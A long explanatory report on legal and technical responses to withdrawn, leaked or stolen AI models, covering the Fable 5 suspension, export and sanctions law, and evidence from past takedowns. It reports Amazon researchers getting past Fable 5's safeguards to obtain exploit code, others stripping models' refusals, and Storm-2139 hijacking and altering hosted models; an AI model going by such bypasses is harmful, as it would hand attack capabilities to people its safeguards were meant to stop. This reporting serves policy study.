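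The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense because guarding a model's weights achieves little once an equally good model is free. A sensible buyer would pay little for stolen weights for the same reason. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a closed model might have lost its protection within a year, depending on how BIS measured power.

BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a policy of not enforcing a regulation doesn't repeal it, so the rule remained legally in effect, as Pillsbury explains. BIS formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), although many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement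 as its end. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal also removed entry 4E091.

When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it used powers other than the control on closed model weights, which remained in the regulations but nobody was enforcing.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of approved organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before the release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign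 military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He gave no technical evidence, and threatened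 "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that evening and left its other models on. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

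Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which let organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The letter didn't lift the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after the public had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

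The two sides never agreed on how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account that a tester had found a few minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that three less capable models (Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the incident down, but it named the models, so the government or anyone else with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government has published no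 results that contradict Anthropic's.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the order followed an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't needed to sign off on it, though they would have to for a licence application. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements can both be true, since strong safeguards on a very capable model may still leave more risk than officials will accept.

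Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China would use the bypass to reach Mythos, but its sources for this are anonymous.

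To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the power to bring the controls back. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost very little, because they could use Kimi K2.7 instead.

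While the models were off, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a request, they get an answer, but the weights stay on the server. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on whether the government defines the export as the weights, the answer or access to the model.

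Export controls are easiest to apply to the weights, because the weights are the technology itself and a foreign engineer who handles them has received it. But as Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights would have affected only some of Anthropic's staff, and might have kept out the researchers who could fix the problem.

The government could argue more plausibly that a model's answers are controlled technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein argues that if a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could itself be technology, and the company would clearly have released it to the user. But Lutnick's letter restricted the whole models and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. It stopped a Canadian lawyer from using them to summarise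 a contract, as well as a spy from using them to write an exploit. A ban that broad would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, which was in dispute.

Commerce's case looks weakest on remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software on a remote server isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January, the House of Representatives also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

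Commerce could reply that a hosted model gives away more than ordinary software does, because a rival can train its own model on enough of that model's answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers this well by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If sharing object code doesn't count as a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why giving access to a chatbot should count as one because of distillation.

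The two powers that Lutnick cited also have problems. One lets BIS impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before, and the four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the statute requires. The other power covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Although Commerce could reasonably fear those services, it used the power to cut off people of every foreign nationality, including citizens of close allies, and Mayer Brown could find no precedent for that.

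Sanctions law wouldn't have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already bars the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", a category that might include a chatbot's answers.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a US customer whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains. A future developer would therefore have to choose, as Anthropic did, between obeying an order of doubtful legality and risking prosecution to test it.

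Most companies would probably obey a letter, and some will comply without one. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June because the government asked it to. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict models from developers that bypass the government's voluntary pre-release review.

BIS has since written a rule on remote access to chips. The November rule that repealed the controls on weights also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes this as closing a way around the existing limits on shipping chips. Because the licence applies to sending the physical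 chip, the rule avoids most of the argument about whether remote use is an export.

The new rule does little to stop Chinese companies from running stolen models. A data centre could give Chinese companies the use of chips totalling 12 million on an official scale of processing performance before needing a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit allows roughly 760 of them. A trillion-weight model needs 25 H100s at 16 bits per weight, so a Chinese company that had bought a stolen model of that size could run about 30 copies within the limit.

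### What the order could do about copies

Anthropic kept the weights throughout the suspension and brought the models back without retraining them. After Lutnick's letter, other people had no copies of the weights to preserve, whereas they did after Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, thousands of people could easily have downloaded it in the three days between its release and the letter, and the exclusion for published material would probably have covered their copies.

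The order also couldn't recover answers users had already collected. A company that had saved Fable 5's answers between 9 and 12 June could keep training on them, as Moonshot may have done for Kimi K3.

An is-informed letter also wouldn't do much about a thief, because it binds the company that receives it, and BIS can't write to someone it hasn't identified. A control-list entry binds everybody, including a thief who sends a file abroad, and serious violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The entry for weights might therefore have helped a prosecutor who could prove that a file had left the country but not how the defendant got it. Without the entry, prosecutors would have to rely mainly on laws against theft and economic espionage, like the ones they used against Linwei Ding, or on the general rules about forbidden users.

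Mythos 5 was harder to get without permission in the two weeks after the first letter than in the four days after the second, when some logins worked again. There is no sign that anyone sold a login.

Most of the harm fell on legitimate users. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CEPA, a US policy institute, concluded that the shutdown had hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors. Business customers also had to check their software as well as their employees' logins. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to look for any internal tool or automated agent that might pass a foreign colleague's request to a restricted model unnoticed.

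### Sanctions on Operation Zero

Export controls restrict items according to their destination, whereas sanctions forbid dealings with a named person or firm whatever the goods are. This makes sanctions better suited to a broker outside US jurisdiction.

On 24 February 2026 the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Peter Williams's stolen tools, together with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and several associates. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists a man in Samara, Russia, whom it links to Zelenyuk, and another in Tashkent, Uzbekistan. The State Department separately sanctioned Zelenyuk, the firm and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Baker McKenzie describes this as the first use of that law, which dates from January 2023.

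The sanctions freeze any property the targets have within US jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with them. They also cover any company in which the targets together own at least half. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges outside the United States can be penalized for some dealings with the targets, so they also have a reason to turn them away.

The February sanctions on Operation Zero change the law for Americans who sell it exploits they developed themselves. Williams was guilty of theft whoever his customer was. Before the sanctions, a US researcher who sold the firm their own exploit might have broken export rules, depending on the product and where it went. Now any sale to the firm is illegal without the Treasury's permission. The firm's published offers were aimed at such researchers.

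The 2023 Act could also apply to the buyer of a stolen model. It covers foreign people and companies that knowingly commit or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The weights of a frontier model would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret. A foreign developer that bought them could lose access to American banks, customers and suppliers, which would seriously harm a company with international business but have little effect on an intelligence service.

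Nobody has publicly linked the sanctions to a frozen account, an abandoned purchase or a change in Operation Zero's prices, so their effect on it is still largely unknown. Its known business is with Russian customers, who don't need American permission to buy, and it paid Williams in cryptocurrency. The sanctions are most likely to affect its supply, since a Western researcher who reads about them may go to another broker, but this would be almost impossible to see from outside. Zelenyuk could also continue under another name, through a company that somebody else owns on paper.

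Commerce's Entity List is a milder measure, which requires a licence to supply US products to a named foreign firm. In November 2021 Commerce added the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group and three other companies that it accused of trafficking in hacking tools. One of the three was Positive Technologies, the Russian firm that later analysed the leaked hacking chatbot service. NSO and Positive Technologies both stayed in business. As of July 2026 Commerce hadn't added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

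### Recall, possession and reporting laws

Other governments and several US states have powers that could apply to a withdrawn, leaked or stolen model, or to the trade in exploits.

| Power | Whom it reaches | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recall of a general-purpose model | The developer | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| British offence on AI tools for child abuse images | Makers, sellers and anyone who has a copy | Part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
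| California's SB 53, incident reports | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, incident reports | Large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Pall Mall code on commercial hacking tools | Governments that endorse it | Voluntary, agreed in April 2025 |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hosted model, a recall would work much like the Fable 5 suspension, but under a published law and with a right to challenge the decision in court. For an open-weight model, the developer could take down its own page and ask others to stop using their copies.

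This power would probably not apply to the people who make uncensored versions. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model counts as its new developer only if the alteration takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The British offence goes further than any of the others because it covers merely possessing the file. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create sexual images of children carries up to five years in prison. The law looks at what the tool was made or adapted for, so owning an ordinary image generator that a criminal could misuse is legal, but owning an add-on trained for this purpose is not, even if the developer of the underlying model published it lawfully and nobody has yet used the add-on. The police still have to find the file, which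 is hard if it is on a private disk. The law is more likely to deter people who host or share such tools openly, or to give the police another charge when they search a suspect's computer for images.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights and sold them to a government, the developer would not have to report it under that definition, at least until somebody got hurt. The developer might still have to tell investors or the customers whose data it had lost.

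New York's law will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These reports can alert officials to a theft while they might still be able to trace the thief, but the reporting requirement places no duty on whoever has the stolen copy.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the irresponsible sale and use of commercial hacking tools. The following year, more than 20 governments endorsed its code of practice, under which they should supervise the companies that sell such tools, use export controls and set rules for their own spy agencies and police. Governments are the main customers for expensive exploits, so rules on what they buy could affect brokers more than a ban on sellers would. A government could, for example, refuse to deal with any broker that won't say where its exploits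 came from. But the code isn't binding, and Russia, where Operation Zero finds its customers, hasn't endorsed it.

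## What happened after past takedowns, seizures and lawsuits

The best measurements of a takedown's effects come from outside AI, from the online trades in illegal drugs and in attacks on websites. Both trades leave traces that researchers can count, such as customer reviews and floods of junk traffic. Researchers compare these counts in the weeks before and after a police operation to learn how many people gave up (deterrence) and how many carried on with another site, name or method (displacement).

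### Darknet drug markets

A darknet market is a website where independent dealers sell mostly drugs and customers leave reviews. People reach it through software that hides their location. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people.

*Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) tracked five of the largest markets for 41 weeks before and 21 weeks after a police operation that closed three of them, including Silk Road 2, but left Agora and Evolution open. Weekly reviews, used as a stand-in for sales, fell for about nine weeks, even on the two open markets, and then rose to about twice their earlier level. The markets had been growing quickly before the operation, so part of that rise would probably have happened anyway.

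Prices hardly moved. This is a little surprising, because under a standard theory of drug enforcement, dealers charge customers more to make up for the risk of arrest.

Dealers were harder to follow, because the researchers could match them only by identical or similar names. Of those who had sold only on the three closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution, the two surviving markets, after four weeks, and 8% after twelve. Among dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets, 81% were still there after twelve weeks. This difference may overstate the deterrent effect, since a dealer who feared that the police had the old site's records had good reason to choose a new name. Buyers seem to have stayed and become more careful, since they gave more of their business to fewer dealers.

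*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* draws on almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets, though the data were too patchy for formal statistical tests. It estimates that Operation Onymous, which involved police from 17 countries, removed 627 vendors, and that 910 were lost when Evolution closed in March 2015. Evolution's operators shut the site themselves and kept the money they were holding for customers. Their fraud did at least as much damage as the police operation, although the two events weren't of equal size because Evolution was by then the largest market.

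*Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024), which Jason Chan of the University of Minnesota co-wrote, comes closer to an experiment. It compares Silk Road 2 after news of arrests among its American participants with Agora and Evolution, which had no such arrests. Transactions per vendor fell by 39% on average and the number of remaining vendors fell by 56%, according to INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web*. Small vendors were the most likely to be deterred.

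Displacement could inflate these figures. If two markets have 100 dealers each and ten move from the policed one to the other, the gap between them becomes 20 dealers, although nobody has stopped selling.

### A market that the police ran

In early July 2017, American agents closed AlphaBay, then the leading darknet market, without announcing it. Many of its users fled to a smaller market, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, turned off the encryption of private messages so that they could read customers' addresses, and then closed the site and announced what they had done. The combined effort was called Operation Bayonet.

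van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at where the displaced vendors went. They took all 220 vendors who joined the next big market, Dream Market, in July and August 2017, and looked up their names and encryption keys in a search engine that covered many markets. Vendors keep the same key for years because customers use it to recognise them. About half of the 220 came from AlphaBay, 8% had sold on both markets, and only 2% (around four people) came from Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable past.

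After the Hansa announcement, the number of arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off while the number of vendors with no known history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh take this as a sign that experienced vendors were abandoning their old names and starting again. They identified a handful who had tried this but made mistakes, such as registering a new key with an old email address.

The evidence is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer vendors could have moved from it. Arrivals from AlphaBay would have levelled off anyway once everyone who wanted to move had moved. Some of the newcomers had presumably not come from another market, and the study doesn't give the share of newcomers in a normal month. It also stops about six weeks after Hansa closed.

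Still, there is good reason to expect the effects of distrust to last longer than those of a site closure. A site's owner can replace a web address in hours for a few dollars, but a vendor who drops a name loses the reviews that persuaded strangers to pay in advance, and then looks like a ripper. The Hansa announcement also cast doubt on markets that police had never touched, because customers couldn't tell which ones those were.

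For someone selling stolen weights, a small loss of trust could be enough to kill a sale. Take a file worth $100,000 more to the buyer than the best free model, with a 30% chance of being genuine and $20,000 of added cost and risk. The most the buyer should pay is $10,000. If fear of a police decoy lowers the chance to 20%, the ceiling becomes

0.2 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $0.

The same fear would also raise the buyer's estimate of the legal risk, which pushes the ceiling below zero.

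But distrust fades, or new customers arrive who never had it. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market* describes the German-led operation that closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than half a million active users and 17,000 listings, in June 2025. Its users had grown comfortable with a darknet market again less than eight years after the Hansa takedown.

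### Attacks for hire

Booters are websites that charge customers, usually $10 to $20 a month, to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Like a reseller of stolen AI access, a booter sells a continuing service to people who couldn't build it themselves.

The first big study of police action against booters is by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019). They had decoy computers that booters mistook for useful relays, which let them count attacks every week from 2014. They then modelled the period from June 2016 to April 2019, roughly as

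ln(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + effect of the intervention.

After an FBI operation in December 2018, for example, attacks were an estimated 32% or so below what the trend and the time of year would have predicted. The estimated effect was −0.393, and e^−0.393 is about 0.675.

This is an interrupted time series, which has no unaffected group for comparison. Collier and colleagues also looked for dips first and matched them to events afterwards, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect of police action. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After police seized the booter Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell clearly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia, where users had less to fear from European police. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge, because the Dutch police had led the operation.

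*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a much larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then running. Twenty-five came back, typically within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned, typically within two days. The typical time operators took to get a site working after buying a new address had fallen from eight hours to two.

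Visits to the revived sites were 80% to 90% lower than before, even though most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones. Yet the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40% after the first wave, and recovered within about six weeks. Many customers must have gone to booters the police had missed, or else the people who stayed away had never bought many attacks. The second wave had almost no measurable effect.

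Some of these researchers had helped the police rank and test the booters, so they weren't independent. But they checked their findings against four sets of attack data, and those findings don't make the operation look good.

Multiplying the size of each fall by its length gives a single measure of the attacks avoided. For example, a 30% fall that lasts ten weeks avoids as many attacks as normally happen in three weeks.

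| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Seizure of Webstresser and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
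| FBI seizures and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Seizure of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Seizure of 11 booters, May 2023 | Little or none | – | About 0 |

The intervention that took the least effort had the largest effect. After a phone call with an FBI agent, the forum's owner closed the section where booters had advertised and customers had compared them. A replacement forum attracted fewer than 800 members before it shut in April 2018. Sentencings had no consistent effect, and several other interventions had no visible effect.

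Police would need eight or nine operations as effective as the one in December 2022 to hold attacks 30% below normal for a year, and what happened in May 2023 suggests that later ones would achieve less. Police have continued anyway. In April 2026 they seized 53 more booter addresses, according to CyberScoop, and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop, according to TechCrunch.

Seizures can also help the services that remain. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. One of the seized services returned under a similar name in March 2019, and attacks began to grow again. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), which describes a separate study of network traffic, found that another seized service had an unused address ready and was among the world's million most popular sites within three days. It concluded that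 seizing the websites did nothing for victims, because the misconfigured computers that booters use to amplify their attacks stayed online.

### Adverts, decoys and payments

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried to reach booter customers by buying Google adverts. People in Britain who searched for booters saw a warning that attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared Britain with the United States, where the adverts were not shown, using an index that starts at 100 in both countries. They estimated that the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 while the adverts ran, and that the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

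That is some of the best evidence of deterrence in these studies, and the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. But British attacks began to grow again in August 2018, about two months after the adverts ended, and Vu and colleagues report mixed results when other European countries copied the idea.

In 2022 the NCA also set up decoy booter websites that showed a warning to anyone who registered. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the larger purpose was to make users worry that the next booter might belong to the police. Vu and colleagues found in forum and chat messages that users felt less safe as the operations went on and that some booter operators quit, but they couldn't separate the effect of the decoys from that of the seizures.

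Payment companies have had some success too. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the operators switched to bitcoin, but most customers didn't follow. At vDOS, one of the largest booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal went on to pay in bitcoin, according to earlier research cited by Collier and colleagues. The service probably still made a profit. Payment pressure on Civitai similarly made the goods less convenient to get without removing them.

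### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a closer parallel to a leaked model than booters or drug markets, which sell a service or a physical product. It is a legitimate program that security teams buy to imitate attacks on their own networks. Criminals got hold of older versions and removed the licence check, and they can copy the result as often as they like. They used one such copy in the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and Microsoft says that over two years hackers used cracked copies in attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices.

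In April 2023, Microsoft, Health-ISAC and Fortra, the owner of Cobalt Strike, went to court together and got permission to seize web addresses tied to criminal use of the program, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). Health-ISAC is a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes this as a change of method, because the company had previously attacked the control systems of one malware family at a time and now wanted hosting companies to remove the cracked copies. In June 2024 the NCA led an international police operation against the remaining copies, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*. SecurityWeek reports that the operation took down nearly 600 servers.

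In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years (*Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*). If that is right, the effect is much larger and longer-lasting than any measured for booters.

Fortra did the counting itself, which weakens the evidence. The company sells Cobalt Strike and ran the campaign, so it had two reasons to want a good number. Press reports, including The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, repeat the company's figure and don't confirm it.

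A criminal who uses Cobalt Strike has to run a server that the infected computers contact. Fortra could count copies by finding those servers, but it couldn't see an unused copy on somebody's disk. The count would also have fallen if criminals hid their servers better or switched to one of several rival tools. So the 80% figure probably describes visible use fairly well, but it doesn't show that four fifths of the copies are gone or that there were fewer attacks.

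Even with those doubts, the campaign was continuous, whereas a booter that returned 19 hours after a seizure would probably be left alone for months. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits an automated system that finds a rogue copy, verifies it and sends a notice to the hosting company. In the United States, Fortra says, attackers now lose a server within a week on average.

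A developer could do much the same to anyone who ran a leaked model as a public service. It would own the rights to the model, as Fortra does to its program, and a hosting company would have little reason to side with the thief. But the method only works if the copy is visible from the internet, and someone who runs a leaked model on their own machine doesn't need to accept outside connections. A developer that has released weights under an irrevocable licence, as Microsoft did with WizardLM 2, also has no grounds for sending the notice.

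### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that a group it calls Storm-2139 was breaking into customers' accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group found the customers' credentials in public sources, altered what the models would do, and resold the access with instructions. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says the images people made this way included sexual images of celebrities.

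Microsoft sued in December 2024, and the court kept the case secret until mid-January, which gave the company time to cancel the stolen access and get permission to seize a website central to the operation (teiss, *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*). In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers of the group's tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had seized the website partly to collect evidence about who they were. Microsoft also said that members of the group began blaming one another after the case became public, which is consistent with the idea that damage to trust matters.

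These are Microsoft's allegations, and it hasn't published data comparable to the weekly attack counts available for booters. The group had also targeted accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so it would still have had something to sell after losing its Azure access.

The wider trade survived, and Google reported that hijacking of AI access increased markedly in 2026. The models had become far more useful in the meantime and more people wanted them, so the increase doesn't prove that the lawsuit failed. A fair test would compare the price and supply of stolen access to Azure and to other companies' services, before and after the seizure. If only the Azure listings became rarer, buyers probably switched to other companies' services.

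In August 2026, Australian police acted against a different part of the supply, the theft of credentials, by arresting two alleged members of TeamPCP. The arrests don't stop criminals from using stolen credentials they already have, but the companies that issued those credentials can cancel them.

### When nobody is charging

Police have also raided people who give files away. The "warez scene" is a loose network of groups that compete to be first to release pirated films, games and software. In a 2014 paper, Décary-Hétu tested the effect of several international operations against the scene. He found no significant change in the number of active groups or the number of files they released, according to a summary he wrote with Giommoni.

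A later raid did reduce new releases, at least at first. In August 2020 police in 18 countries took down at least 29 sites. New releases had numbered 1,944 on the Wednesday before and began to drop sharply as soon as rumours of the raids spread, according to TorrentFreak's *Scene Bust Triggered Historic Drop in Pirate Releases* (2020). Many operators whom the police hadn't reached switched off their own servers as a precaution. TechSpot's *Major bust targeting SPARKS group* reports that within weeks music releases were recovering quickly.

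Both studies count new releases. Neither the raids nor the precautions removed the films that people had already downloaded. Similarly, pressure on the few accounts that produce most of the compressed uncensored versions of models might slow new releases, but existing copies would stay on thousands of disks. The slowdown might also be small, because making another version now takes one command.

### What there is to target

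In these cases, police and companies have targeted the host, the seller, the payment, trust between the parties, and the buyer. Not every form of the trade in models has all five.

| Target | Paid access to a hosted model | Paid copy of a file | Free copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The reseller's website and servers | The forum that carries the advert | The download page, but not torrents or private disks |
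| Seller | Runs a continuing business | May deal only once | Often anonymous, sometimes within their rights |
| Payment | Frequent, so there is more to trace or block | One, probably in cryptocurrency | None |
| Trust | Matters less, since customers can test the service daily | Essential, since the buyer risks a large sum | Matters for malware and tampering |
| Buyer | Many, and some are careless about their identity | Few, and some may be governments | Many, often breaking no law |

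Resellers of access are the most vulnerable to disruption. They need a website, customers and a steady supply of fresh logins, and a developer can cancel the logins without a court order. The booter studies suggest that seizing a reseller's site once would take it offline for a few days and drive away most of its visitors, who would find another reseller. Repeating the seizure every week, as Fortra does with servers, should work better.

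When a model file is sold for money, there is usually no business to shut down. The sale depends on trust, and buyers already struggle to tell a thief who has the file from a scammer, so decoy sellers are the natural way to disrupt it. The sanctions on Operation Zero put pressure on the seller's side of the same kind of deal. Neither measure would do much against a government that steals the file instead of buying it.

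When copies are free, enforcement can target only the host and the uploader, and this kind of sharing is the easiest to move elsewhere. Users only have to upload the file again, as Civitai's did, without having to find customers again as a displaced drug seller would.

Across these cases, the main result over a period of months was displacement. Some people were deterred, but they were mainly the least committed: small dealers, teenagers who saw a warning, and customers who wouldn't bother with bitcoin. Vu and colleagues cite an analysis of cybercrime forums that also found only minor deterrence, with users saying they had moved to other sites, changed their practices or given up. Whether such limited deterrence is a success depends on who does the harm. Most of the people who made sexual images with Civitai's add-ons were probably casual users, and deterring even half of them would have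 spared many victims. A gang that wants a model for ransomware, or an intelligence service, is much more like the dealers who changed their names and resumed selling.

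## Tests of technical safeguards on model weights

Police and courts mostly pursue people, usually after a model has been stolen or leaked. A developer can also protect the weights by making them harder to steal, marking them so that copies can be traced, or leaving out abilities that a thief would want. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed, so nobody knows how well these measures work against a real thief. The evidence comes from expert opinion and laboratory tests, mostly on models much smaller than frontier models.

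### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for weights, each named for the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
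| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection |

The levels summarise interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, not the results of trial attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could do much against a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

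According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have promised to protect model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

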